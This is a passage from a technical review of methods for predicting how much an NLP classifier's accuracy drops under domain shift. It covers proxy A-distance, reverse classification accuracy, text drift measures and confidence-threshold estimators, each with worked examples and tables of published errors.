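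If C scores 90% and the new classifier 82%, RCA is 8 points. RCA relies on bad labels for restaurant reviews producing a bad classifier for book reviews. But the new classifier will probably score lower than C even without a domain shift, because it learns from C's imperfect labels. Elsahar and Gallé therefore also tried RCA*, which compares the new classifier with one trained on fresh book reviews labelled by C. If that classifier scores 87%, RCA* is 5 points.

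Both versions can miss the errors that matter. Suppose C labels "we waited an hour" as praise. The new classifier learns the same mistake, but the phrase hardly occurs in book reviews, so the test on book reviews doesn't reveal it. The signal can also raise a false alarm. Even if C labels every restaurant review correctly, the new classifier learns nothing about plots or prose, and may do badly on book reviews for that reason alone.

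The confidence signal takes much less computation, since it requires no second model. It is the fall in mean confidence from source to target. Difference of confidences uses the same quantity, but here it is only an input to a regression. Elsahar and Gallé calculate it once with raw confidence and once after temperature scaling on labelled source texts.

### From a signal to an accuracy drop

None of these signals directly measures accuracy on the target. To convert them into a predicted drop in accuracy, Elsahar and Gallé assume that the user has labelled test sets from several domains besides the source and the target. They calculate the signal and the true drop in accuracy for each of these domains, then fit a straight line. Suppose PAD* is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in three such domains, and the drops are 3, 5 and 7 points. A new domain with a PAD* of 0.75 then has a predicted drop of 6 points,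 so a model with 90% accuracy on the source should have about 84% there.

They fit a separate line for each trained model. Their blog post, *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process*, explains that a signal follows accuracy more closely within one model than across models. Two models can lose different amounts of accuracy at the same distance, as one would expect from the hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained.

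The sentiment data were English reviews from 21 Amazon categories, the business-review site Yelp and the film site IMDB. Reviews with one to three stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive. Each of the 23 domains served as the source for the other 22, which gives 506 shifts. The training sets had 10,000 reviews and the test sets 1,000. The tagging data covered eight kinds of English text, including emails, blogs and newsgroup posts, which gives 56 shifts. The baseline for every signal always predicts the average drop over the other labelled domains.

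Two features of the sentiment data make the task easier than it would be for a company. About half the reviews in every domain were positive, so the experiment contains almost no label shift. Some domains were also closely related, such as print and electronic political books, so the regression for one could be fitted using data from the other.

### The errors

The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of the predicted drop, in percentage points.

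| Signal | Sentiment | Tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 5.20 | 1.06 |
| RCA | 2.88 | 1.08 |
| RCA* | 2.92 | 1.05 |
| Fall in raw confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 |
| Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 |
| All signals together | 2.22 | 1.03 |

On sentiment, every signal cut the baseline's error by more than 40%, and PAD* cut it by nearly 60%. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the test. If a model's long-run accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 reviews is off by 0.9 points on average, so even a perfect estimator would have an MAE of about that size.

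At an accuracy of 85%, labelling roughly 200 reviews in each target domain would give about the same average error as PAD*, and labelling 30 would match the baseline. PAD* can therefore save a useful amount of labelling in each target domain, but fitting the line requires many labelled domains.

PAD* also had the smallest maximum error on sentiment, 4.64 points against 12.77 for the baseline. These maxima are probably averages for the worst domain rather than the largest single errors, because the maximum reported for PAD* on tagging is 0.99 and the mean is 0.89. It would be very odd for 56 separate errors to have a maximum so close to their mean. A prediction for a single target domain could therefore be off by more than the reported maximum.

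The tagging results are much weaker. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their signals improved significantly on the baseline, but in their table PAD, calibrated confidence and RCA did worse than the baseline, and RCA* was better by only 0.01 points. Only PAD* and raw confidence did noticeably better, by 0.17 points each. With eight domains, this is weak evidence that either signal works for tagging.

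Guessing the average drop was already accurate to about a point, which left less room for improvement. There were also few domains to learn from. A line fitted to six or seven points will have some slope even if the signal is useless, and that slope makes predictions worse than the plain average. The combined regression had six signals and an intercept, so about as many coefficients as data points. For tagging, Elsahar and Gallé also lacked fresh source text, so they trained RCA*'s comparison model on text from other domains, and the correction no longer isolated the loss that occurs without a domain shift.

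Calibration made little difference on sentiment and raised the error on tagging from 0.89 to 1.12. A regression can already correct for some miscalibration. If a model's confidence falls by half as much as its accuracy, for example, the regression can double the slope. Temperature scaling is more useful when one reads confidence directly as accuracy.

### A tag that gives away the domain

Elsahar and Gallé then designed a shift to defeat PAD. They repeated the sentiment experiment with one marker at the start of every source text and a different one at the start of every target text. The markers are unrelated to whether a review is positive, but they make it trivial to tell the domains apart.

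| Signal | MAE with markers, in points |
|---|---|
| Average drop (baseline) | 4.35 |
| RCA | 3.63 |
| RCA* | 3.67 |
| Fall in raw confidence | 2.88 |
| Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.81 |
| PAD | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 4.60 |
| All signals together | 3.02 |

PAD matched the baseline exactly because a regression on a constant signal can only predict the average. The domain classifier made no errors, so PAD was at its maximum for every target domain, however much accuracy fell there. PAD* did slightly worse than the baseline, while the confidence signals had almost the same error as before.

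The failure of PAD* surprised Elsahar and Gallé, who expected the model to learn to ignore the marker. But a sentiment model trained only on source texts gets the same marker every time, so nothing in its training teaches it that changing the marker leaves the sentiment the same.

Depth made a large difference. In models with two layers, the hidden layer still separated the domains almost perfectly, so PAD* was close to its maximum everywhere. In models with five layers, PAD* varied again from domain to domain and was useful for prediction. Elsahar and Gallé suggest that higher layers learn to ignore the marker. Shallow networks may therefore explain much of the poor overall result, since 14 of the 23 best sentiment models in the experiment without markers had only one LSTM layer. Current language models have dozens of layers, but these experiments can't show whether their last layers drop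 such clues. They may keep them, because broad pretraining gives a model many uses for information about where a text comes from.

Real collections contain many natural markers. Elsahar (2019) mentions dates, titles and emojis in *Predicting When Machine Learning Models Fail*, a talk about the same work, and product names are also markers in reviews. PAD can therefore be near its maximum for a harmless change of topic, and it then can't distinguish that change from a harmful one. *Failing Loudly* (2018) recommends labelling the texts that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and checking whether the model gets them right.

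The marker test gives good reason for caution about PAD, but it doesn't establish that confidence is the safer signal in general. Elsahar and Gallé built a shift that changes the distance without changing the task, but not one that leaves the model confident and wrong. For example, the classifier that treats "predictable" as negative may be just as confident when it labels a review of "predictably excellent" cooking as negative.

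### How many labelled domains the regression needs

The main practical drawback is that the regressions need labelled test sets from other domains. Elsahar and Gallé repeated the regressions with random subsets of the domains and judged the error acceptable with only three. Three points are weak support for a line, since any two points fit one perfectly. Elsahar's slides report the best results with four sets and with all of them.

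| Task | Labelled test sets | MAE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 22 | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | 4 | 3.1 |
| Tagging | 7 | 0.89 |
| Tagging | 4 | 1.03 |

Four sets are clearly better than the baseline of 5.2 on sentiment, but on tagging they remove nearly all of the small advantage over the baseline of 1.06.

The regression saves labels only after about 45 target domains. Its four test sets of 1,000 reviews require 4,000 labels, while labelling about 90 reviews in a target domain would give a similar error of 3.1 points. Smaller test sets might work nearly as well, and a company may already have labelled data from earlier projects. The company can also reuse the labels for each new model. But for a company with one classifier and one new kind of review, labelling a few hundred target reviews is simpler and more accurate.

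### Later tests and objections

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, studied the same kind of distance in BERT, using 12 pairs of Amazon domains. They trained BERT in four ways and measured how well a classifier could tell the domains apart using BERT's summary vector for each text. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 89.9%. A method designed to reduce the distance had the lowest accuracy, 87.7%. Further pretraining on target text reduced the distance by a similar amount and reached 90.8%. Their own method reached 91.7%, although it hardly reduced the distance compared with ordinary training. They conclude that distance and target accuracy were not correlated.

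Karouzos and colleagues compared four training methods averaged over the same domains, while Elsahar and Gallé held the model fixed and compared domains, so this isn't a direct replication. PAD* could rank target domains well for one model and still be useless for choosing between models. The BERT results suggest that the accuracy of newer models varies less across domains. With ordinary training, accuracy was between 87.2% and 93.3% on all 12 pairs, so guessing the average for every pair would have been fairly accurate.

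Other researchers have applied the regression to new tasks. *Switching Contexts* (2021) fits three-parameter curves that predict model scores from text distance, for finding names in text and for natural language inference with BERT. The mean errors were about 2 to 4 points. Curves this flexible can closely fit a handful of datasets, so the errors on a new dataset may be larger.

In *DA-Pred*, Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri (2025) applied the idea to a much newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which summarized texts from 14 datasets. They predicted the change in a combined quality score from one dataset to another. Their preferred regression explained 92% of the variation, compared with 41% for one that used only word overlap and similar counts. The 92% is far better than the earlier results, but the test is easier. The inputs include the model's scores on the source dataset, and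 the quantity to predict is the source score minus the target score. If the pairs cover all combinations of datasets, the source score alone explains about half the variation. Different pairs also share datasets, so unless the cross-validation kept whole datasets apart, the regression could learn how hard each dataset is and use this in the test. Elsahar and Gallé avoided this problem by leaving the target domain out of every regression.

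Evidence from tabular data is less favourable to discrepancy. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) reports that, on ten datasets, predictors based on measures of shift did not generalize to unseen domains, while error predictors consistently did better. Those predictors learned from artificial changes to the data, so the result may reflect the training examples as much as the signals.

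Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object to both halves of the approach. Regressions require labelled domains that resemble the coming shift, which a user may not know in advance. The classical bounds are usually too loose to be informative, partly because they must hold for every model in H when the user cares about only one. They consider only that model and train a critic, a simple second model that agrees with it as much as possible on the source and disagrees as much as possible on the target. If the two disagree on 3% of source examples and 23% of target examples, a source error of 8% gives an upper limit of 28%, plus a small allowance for sampling. The limit holds if the model's disagreement with the true labels doesn't increase from source to target by more than its disagreement with the critic does.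 It held in nearly all their tests, but those were on images. As an estimate of accuracy, it was about as good as existing methods.

Rammouz and colleagues raise a different doubt about this line of work, that a signal may follow accuracy in aggregate without reliably showing which of two datasets will be harder. Elsahar and Gallé report errors in points but no rank correlations, so their results can't settle this. An MAE of 2.15 is small enough to separate a domain where accuracy falls by 15 points from one where it falls by 3, but often too large to rank drops of 5 and 7 points correctly.

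## Word counts against embeddings as predictors of accuracy

The proxy A-distance is one of many measures of the discrepancy between domains, and it requires a new classifier for every pair. Distances between word counts take much less computation. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these distances predict losses in accuracy as well as measures that use contextual embeddings like BERT's. They generally did, though no measure predicted the losses very well.

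### Twelve measures on three tasks

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one domain at a time and tested it on the others. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging in eight kinds of English text, finding names of people, places and organizations in another eight, and classifying sentiment in five kinds of review. This gave 132 pairs of training and test domains, with 56 for each of the first two tasks and 20 for sentiment. For each task, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the drop in F-score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

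They sort the measures into three groups. Geometric measures, such as cosine distance, compare vectors. Information-theoretic measures compare probability distributions, usually word frequencies. These include the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is large when words common in one collection are rare in the other. Higher-order measures include the proxy A-distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with four different kernels, and CORAL, which compares the covariance matrices of the embeddings. Vocabulary overlap, the share of the target's words that also occur in the source, falls outside these groups. The table shows nine of the twelve measures.

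| Measure | Computed from | Tagging | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | Word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary overlap | Word lists | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Proxy A-distance | DistilBERT classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | Embeddings | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
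| Wasserstein | Embeddings | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | Embeddings | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | Embeddings | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Vocabulary overlap has negative correlations because more overlap goes with a smaller drop in performance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence came within 0.07 of the best measure on tagging and almost tied with it on named entity recognition, and on sentiment it beat every measure that uses DistilBERT. Cosine distance, though very popular, was close to useless on two of the three tasks. Results also depended heavily on the kernel. The rational quadratic kernel was best on named entity recognition and among the worst on tagging, while the Gaussian kernel did the reverse. Without target labels, an analyst can't tell which kernel suits the task.

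I would not read much into the smaller differences. Even if the 56 shifts were independent, a correlation of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.11, and they aren't independent because each domain appears in 14 of them.

One domain may explain much of the sentiment correlations, which look the strongest. Four of the five domains are Amazon product categories and the fifth is film reviews. Models trained on products lost 13 to 19 points on film reviews, while the other 16 shifts ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 9. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the drop and a variable equal to 1 when the target is film reviews, and 0 otherwise, is 0.87, higher than for any of the twelve measures. A measure could therefore do well just by rating film reviews as far from product reviews, even if it couldn't predict which product category would be harder.

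Film reviews are also harder than product reviews. The model trained on film reviews scored only 83 on them, while the product models scored 91 to 94 on their own domains. The model trained on baby products fell from 94 on its own domain to 75 on films, but 11 of those 19 points are the difference between its 94 and the film model's 83. Only the other 8 come from training on the wrong domain, which is the part one would expect distance to predict.

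In a starker example, from name-finding, the model trained on news scored 90 on news and 37 on tweets, a drop of 53 points. The model trained on tweets scored 50 on tweets and 66 on news, a gain of 16. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, so any prediction of the change in score from it alone must be wrong by at least 34 points for one of the two models.

### Why pooling over source models can mislead

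Each correlation in the table pools results from several trained models, but a user typically wants to know how one model will do on different targets. Suppose model A loses 2 points on every target, all at distances of about 0.3, and model B loses 10 points on every target, all at distances of about 0.8. The pooled correlation between distance and loss is then nearly perfect, even though distance doesn't help predict which targets are harder for either model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) derives the general version of this problem, in which a measure looks predictive in pooled data but predicts nothing within any group.

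Pooling can also hide a real relation. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, trained three multilingual models to find names in one African language and tested them in another, using 132 language pairs per model. They measured how much closer a sentence's embedding is to that of its translation than to those of other sentences, and correlated this difference with the F-score in the new language.

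| Model | Mean similarity gap | Mean F-score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All three pooled | | | −0.18 |

Within each model, scores were higher for more similar languages. The pooled correlation is negative because AfriBERTa has the largest similarity gaps and the lowest scores, which reflects differences between the models rather than between the languages. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

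Separating the three pretrained models doesn't fully solve the problem, because each becomes a different model when trained on a different source language. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.86 between a model's score in a new language and its score in its source language. One text feature that had seemed to predict transfer was no longer significant after adjustment for the source score. These two studies concern languages, but the same problem arises with domains, which is a good reason to fit a separate line for each trained model, as Elsahar and Gallé did.

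### Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift

Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, also fit a separate regression for each model, but they don't need labelled test sets from several domains because they measure the distance to the training set from each text instead of from a whole collection. A thousand labelled book reviews therefore provide a thousand data points for the regression instead of one.

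They split the distance into three parts. Vocabulary drift measures how unusual a text's content words are, which are mainly its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs:

V(x) = −(1/n) Σ log P_train(w)

The sum runs over the n content words in text x, and P_train(w) is word w's share of all content words in the training set. Suppose "soup" is 1 in 10,000 of the content words in book reviews and "cold" is 1 in 1,000. With natural logarithms, "The soup was cold" has a vocabulary drift of (9.2 + 6.9)/2 ≈ 8.1. A review whose content words each have a share of 1 in 100 has a drift of 4.6.

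Structural drift does the same for grammar. A program labels each word with its part of speech, and the measure is the average surprise at each label given the previous four:

S(x) = −(1/m) Σ log P_train(tag_i | tag_{i−1}, …, tag_{i−4})

Here m is the number of words. A restaurant review like "Cold soup, rude waiter, never again" would have high structural drift if the book reviews are written in full sentences.

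Semantic drift covers words that stay the same but change their meaning, such as "dry" in "dry prose" and "dry chicken":

M(x) = (1/n) Σ LSC(w)

LSC(w), short for lexical semantic change, is the average cosine distance between the embedding of w in text x and its embeddings in the training set. The embeddings come from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, before any training on the task. This is only one kind of change in meaning, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. (Rammouz and colleagues use the same name for a baseline that compares the texts of labels, so its poor results don't count against this measure.)

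A logistic regression then turns the three numbers into the probability that the model is right about a text:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b₁V + b₂S + b₃M)))

Chang and colleagues fit *a* and the three slopes on labelled source texts only. They estimate accuracy on a target domain by averaging these probabilities over its unlabelled texts.

### Ranking single texts and estimating accuracy

They tested this with RoBERTa models trained on Amazon reviews from 43 product categories, on Amazon reviews from 15 years, and on five kinds of text in MNLI, the inference dataset that McCoy and colleagues used. Models trained on reviews from one year were tested only on reviews from later years.

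The measure for single texts is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen text the model gets right has a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen text it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure for whole datasets is the root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. It is shown as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy doesn't change. The table shows the results on new domains.

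| Predictor | Categories: AUC | Error | Years: AUC | Error | MNLI: AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.52 | 98% | 0.53 | 106% | 0.50 | 119% |
| Embedding distance, before task training | 0.56 | 94% | 0.56 | 92% | 0.51 | 108% |
| Vocabulary drift alone | 0.57 | 52% | 0.57 | 106% | 0.50 | 82% |
| All three drifts | 0.60 | 52% | 0.60 | 85% | 0.53 | 81% |
| Embedding distance, after task training | 0.82 | 82% | 0.83 | 237% | 0.68 | 142% |

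The three drifts together estimated accuracy better than any earlier measure on all three collections, with errors about 17% lower on average than those of the best earlier measure. But they barely beat chance at picking out the texts that a model gets wrong. Distances between embeddings from the trained model ranked single texts far better than anything else, but on two of the three collections their accuracy estimates were worse than assuming no change in accuracy.

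In one case, a model trained on telephone conversations fell from 87.9% accuracy to 84.1% on fiction. The three drifts had an AUC of only 0.53, but the accuracy estimate based on them was off by 0.9 points. The estimate based on the trained model's embedding distances was off by 7.2 points, even though those distances had a higher AUC of 0.70.

These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten restaurant reviews. A predictor that gives those eight a 99% chance of being classified correctly and the other two a 95% chance ranks them perfectly, but its accuracy estimate is about 98%, 18 points too high. A predictor that gives all ten an 80% chance can't rank them, but its accuracy estimate is exactly right. The first predictor is more useful for choosing which reviews to send to a person, and the second for deciding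 whether to use the classifier at all.

Why would the trained model's embeddings rank texts so well? My guess at the mechanism would be confidence in another form.

Training on sentiment tends to pull positive and negative reviews into two clusters, so the distance partly reflects whether a review lies inside a cluster or between the two. Chang and colleagues conclude that the order of these distances carries over to new domains but their size does not. A change of topic can move every embedding and so shift all the predicted probabilities.

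The Jensen-Shannon divergence did much worse here than in the study by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, but they compared whole collections, while Chang and colleagues compared one short review with a training set. With so little text, the divergence is high whether or not the review is unusual.

The changes in accuracy were also small, averaging −1.0 points across categories, −0.2 across years and −1.8 on MNLI, and some models did better on new domains than on their own. The reported averages and spreads imply that assuming no change gave errors of about 1.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points. The regression on the three drifts reduced these to roughly 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points. On MNLI, at an accuracy of 85%, that is like estimating accuracy from 160 labelled target texts instead of 110. This gain is useful for a method that needs no target labels, but the experiment can't show whether the regression would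 predict as well if accuracy fell by 15 points.

### Tests with newer models

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, found much larger losses in accuracy. They took Wikipedia passages from six question-answering datasets, collected later edits of them, and used sentence embeddings to compare each edited passage with the version in a model's training data. They then sorted the passages into ten bins by similarity. Across eight open language models, the correlation between similarity and accuracy averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Human accuracy on the same questions showed no consistent decline.

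In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on yes/no questions fell from 71.1% in the most similar bin to 12.5% in one of the least similar. Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy probably fell so far below that because Wu and colleagues removed every question that the model could answer without the passage. If the model ignores the passage and repeats its original answer, it gets every remaining question wrong. The drop would be smaller on the full set of questions.

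The evidence is less encouraging when the shifts are of different kinds. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on real prompts to a chatbot and tested them under 192 shifts. They measured similarity with MAUVE, which compares two collections of embeddings and is near 1 when they match. They measured performance by having GPT-4o compare each model's responses with those of a model trained on prompts like the test prompts.

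| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Share of comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Later prompts | 0.54 | 44% |
| Different group of users | 0.61 | 87% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% |

Over time, similarity fell and losses rose. But losses were about twice as large for a new group of users as for a later period, although the new users' prompts were slightly more similar to the training prompts. The study design may explain part of this difference, because the two models in the time comparison learned from overlapping periods and so had similar training data. The outcome is also a win rate rather than accuracy, so the results don't directly test accuracy estimation.

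*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found a similar pattern for a different outcome, the benefit of including specialized text in pretraining. When the researchers varied only the amount of Japanese text, every discrepancy correlated strongly with the benefit. When they compared music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, which domain was closest to the general training text depended on the discrepancy used. A discrepancy may therefore work well for one gradual change, such as change over time, but fail to compare changes of different kinds.

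### When a discrepancy is the better tool

The best argument for discrepancy is that it doesn't require the model's probabilities. Suppose the bookseller offers its classifier through an online service that returns only "positive" or "negative". The restaurant company can't calculate confidence, but it can still calculate vocabulary and structural drift if it has the book reviews. Chang and colleagues also point out that the same measurements can be used for several models. But the method requires the training texts, or a good sample of them, and most developers of large language models don't publish theirs.

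Word-based discrepancies can also show what has changed. Vocabulary drift is an average over words, so an analyst can list the words that raise it most. If "undercooked" is one in a million content words in book reviews, each appearance adds 13.8 to the sum, three times as much as a word with a share of 1 in 100. Harmless dish names will also be high on the list, but the analyst can use it to choose reviews to label, such as 50 that contain "undercooked". A fall in mean confidence from 93% to 88% doesn't show why it happened.

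## Thresholds on confidence: emotion, emoji and banking-intent classification

An analyst who can see the model's probabilities can use simpler methods than a regression on distances. Average confidence (AC), difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC) all estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on the target texts. None of them requires labelled test sets from other domains. AC uses no source labels, while DoC and ATC use one labelled source set that the model didn't train on. The three methods can produce quite different estimates from the same probabilities.

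### Three estimates from the same twenty reviews

Let C_S and C_T be the model's mean confidence on the source and target texts, and A_S its accuracy on the source texts. The estimates of target accuracy are

AC = C_T

DoC = A_S − (C_S − C_T)

ATC = 1 − (share of target texts with a score below t)

ATC usually uses the confidence itself as its score. It sets the threshold t so that the share of source texts scoring below t equals the source error, 1 − A_S.

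The next table shows invented results for a sentiment classifier on ten book reviews and ten restaurant reviews. The analyst can't see the last column.

| Book reviews: confidence | Right? | Restaurant reviews: confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.96 | yes |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.94 | yes |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.90 | no |
| 0.93 | no | 0.87 | yes |
| 0.91 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
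| 0.88 | yes | 0.81 | yes |
| 0.84 | yes | 0.78 | no |
| 0.70 | no | 0.69 | yes |
| 0.65 | yes | 0.62 | no |

Mean confidence on the restaurant reviews is 84%, so AC estimates an accuracy of 84%. On the book reviews, mean confidence is 88% and accuracy is 80%. Confidence is 4 points lower on the restaurant reviews, so DoC subtracts 4 points from 80% and estimates an accuracy of 76%.

The source error is 20%, so ATC needs a threshold that puts two of the ten book reviews below it. A threshold of 0.84 works, since only the reviews with confidences of 0.70 and 0.65 fall below it. Four restaurant reviews are also below 0.84, so ATC estimates an error of 40% and an accuracy of 60%. The true accuracy is 70%, and DoC's estimate happens to be the closest.

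ATC's estimate changes only when a text's confidence crosses the threshold. If the restaurant review at 0.85 had a confidence of 0.83 instead, ATC would fall from 60% to 50%, but DoC would fall only from 76% to 75.8%. If the review at 0.98 dropped to 0.86, DoC would fall by 1.2 points and ATC would stay the same. With thousands of reviews, each crossing would change ATC's estimate by far less than 10 points, but the estimate would still depend on how many texts lie on each side of the threshold.

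Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) introduced DoC in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* and tested it on images. They use it directly, as above, and also as the input to a regression fitted on labelled domains, much as Elsahar and Gallé had done for text, using the fall in confidence. If the target contains only some of the source's classes, they calculate confidence and source accuracy only for the shared classes. A bank would need this correction if it used a classifier for 77 kinds of query in an app that handles only 20 of them.

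AC and DoC give the same estimate when mean confidence on the source data equals source accuracy. Temperature scaling on source data brings these two numbers close together, so the two estimates usually differ little.

Implementing these methods from the papers requires checking the signs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which introduced ATC, prints a DoC formula for the target error in which a fall in confidence wrongly lowers the estimated error. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) give the correct formula in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. Maaz and colleagues write the ATC rule for any performance measure between 0 and 1, but it makes sense only for error. If it were used for accuracy, having more texts below the threshold would raise the estimated accuracy.

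### When the threshold carries over

ATC in effect counts the model as right on every text at or above the threshold and wrong on every text below it. It miscounts many texts this way. Among the book reviews, the model is wrong at 0.93, above the threshold, and right at 0.65, below it. These two miscounts cancel, as the choice of threshold guarantees on the source. Among the restaurant reviews, the model is wrong on one review above the threshold and right on two below it, so ATC underestimates accuracy by one review in ten, or 10 points.

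ATC therefore works on a new domain if the two kinds of mistake still balance there. Garg and colleagues prove that the mistakes balance in a simple model with two clues to the label. One clue is always reliable but varies in strength. The other, which might be a single word, usually agrees with the label but sometimes contradicts it.

Suppose the word agrees with the label in 90% of book reviews, and a classifier that relies on both clues gets all of these right. It gets half of the other 10% wrong, so its error is 5%. It is also least confident on that 10%, because the two clues conflict there. If the threshold is set so that 5% of all book reviews fall below it, those will be half of the conflicting ones. If the clues conflict in 40% of restaurant reviews, the true error and the share below the threshold are both 20%.

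This works because only the proportions of the two groups change. If the reviews within the groups change too, ATC can be biased. In the same model, Garg and colleagues remove the examples with the strongest reliable clue, which would be like a target domain with no emphatic reviews, and ATC then overestimates accuracy.

### Why only the order of the scores matters

ATC can use any score that is high when the model puts most of the probability on one label and low when it spreads the probability evenly. Garg and colleagues tried the confidence, which is the maximum probability, and the negative entropy, Σ p_j log p_j. Other candidates are the length, or L² norm, of the probability vector, √(Σ p_j²), and different measures of its distance from the uniform vector, which gives every label the same probability. Maaz and colleagues asked whether the choice of score makes a difference.

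Their starting point is that two scores that rank all predictions in the same order give the same ATC estimate. The threshold is the score of one particular source text, 0.84 in the table above. A second score with the same order has the same source texts below that one, so that text still sets the threshold and the same target texts fall below it. For example, squaring every confidence moves the threshold from 0.84 to about 0.71, but the same four restaurant reviews are still below it.

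With two labels, nearly all the common scores have the same order. A prediction is then (a, 1 − a), where a is the larger probability and lies between 0.5 and 1. It is enough to show that each score rises whenever a rises:

- The maximum probability is a itself.
- The squared L² norm is 2a² − 2a + 1, which rises for a above 0.5. The square root doesn't change the order.
- The L¹ distance from (0.5, 0.5), which adds up the absolute differences, is 2a − 1.
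- The squared L² distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 2(a − 0.5)².
- The negative entropy has the slope log a − log(1 − a), which is positive for a above 0.5.

The Jensen-Shannon distance from (0.5, 0.5) also rises. ATC therefore gives the same estimate for a two-label sentiment classifier whichever of these six scores it uses. Temperature scaling doesn't change the estimate either, because with two labels it changes the confidences but not their order. Garg and colleagues had already noted both points for their two scores. The choice of score and temperature scaling can both affect AC and DoC, because these methods depend on the confidence values themselves.

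The result fails with three labels. Maaz and colleagues compare the predictions (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which have the same maximum probability but squared L² norms of 0.38 and 0.50. Maximum probability ranks (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) above (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the L² norm and negative entropy both rank them in the opposite order.

The L² norm and the L² distance from the uniform vector rank examples identically for any number of labels k, because Σ(p_j − 1/k)² = Σp_j² − 1/k. The six scores therefore give five different rankings.

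These examples suggest a reason to prefer maximum probability, though the paper doesn't give it. If the model is calibrated, its answer has a 55% chance of being right for (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) and a 50% chance for (0.5, 0.5, 0). The L² norm and entropy rate the second prediction as more confident because it rules out a label, even though it gives the other two equal probability. The argument is weaker for a badly calibrated model, where the rest of the vector may contain useful information.

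Maaz and colleagues also point out that nobody has explained why the score has to measure confidence. Part of the answer is that a random score would put the same share of texts below the threshold in both domains, so ATC would always estimate that accuracy hadn't changed. ATC can detect a change only if the score is related to the model's errors, and confidence is the obvious candidate.

### Errors on tweets and banking queries

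Maaz and colleagues trained DistilBERT on three datasets to compare the scores on tasks with more than two labels. Emotion contains tweets, each labelled with one of six emotions. The emoji task from TweetEval, a collection of Twitter tasks, has 20 possible labels. Banking77 contains online queries to a bank, each labelled with one of 77 intents (what the customer wants).

They trained one model on only the first two labels, another on the first three, and so on up to the full set. This gave 100 models, 76 of them for Banking77. For each model, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the validation set, each drawn at random with replacement and the same size as that set. They fitted each estimator on every sample and compared its estimate with the model's measured accuracy on the test set.

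The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points for a selection of these settings. The column headed L² stands for both L² scores.

| Task and number of labels | ATC: maximum | ATC: entropy | ATC: L² | ATC: L¹ | ATC: Jensen-Shannon | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| Emotion, 6 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 2.97 |
| Emoji, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.32 |
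| Emoji, 20 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 3.67 |
| Banking, 2 | 11.02 | 11.02 | 11.02 | 11.02 | 11.02 | 36.19 |
| Banking, 11 | 12.26 | 6.83 | 7.38 | 5.26 | 6.34 | 16.63 |
| Banking, 24 | 16.40 | 17.32 | 17.57 | 17.79 | 17.30 | 15.14 |
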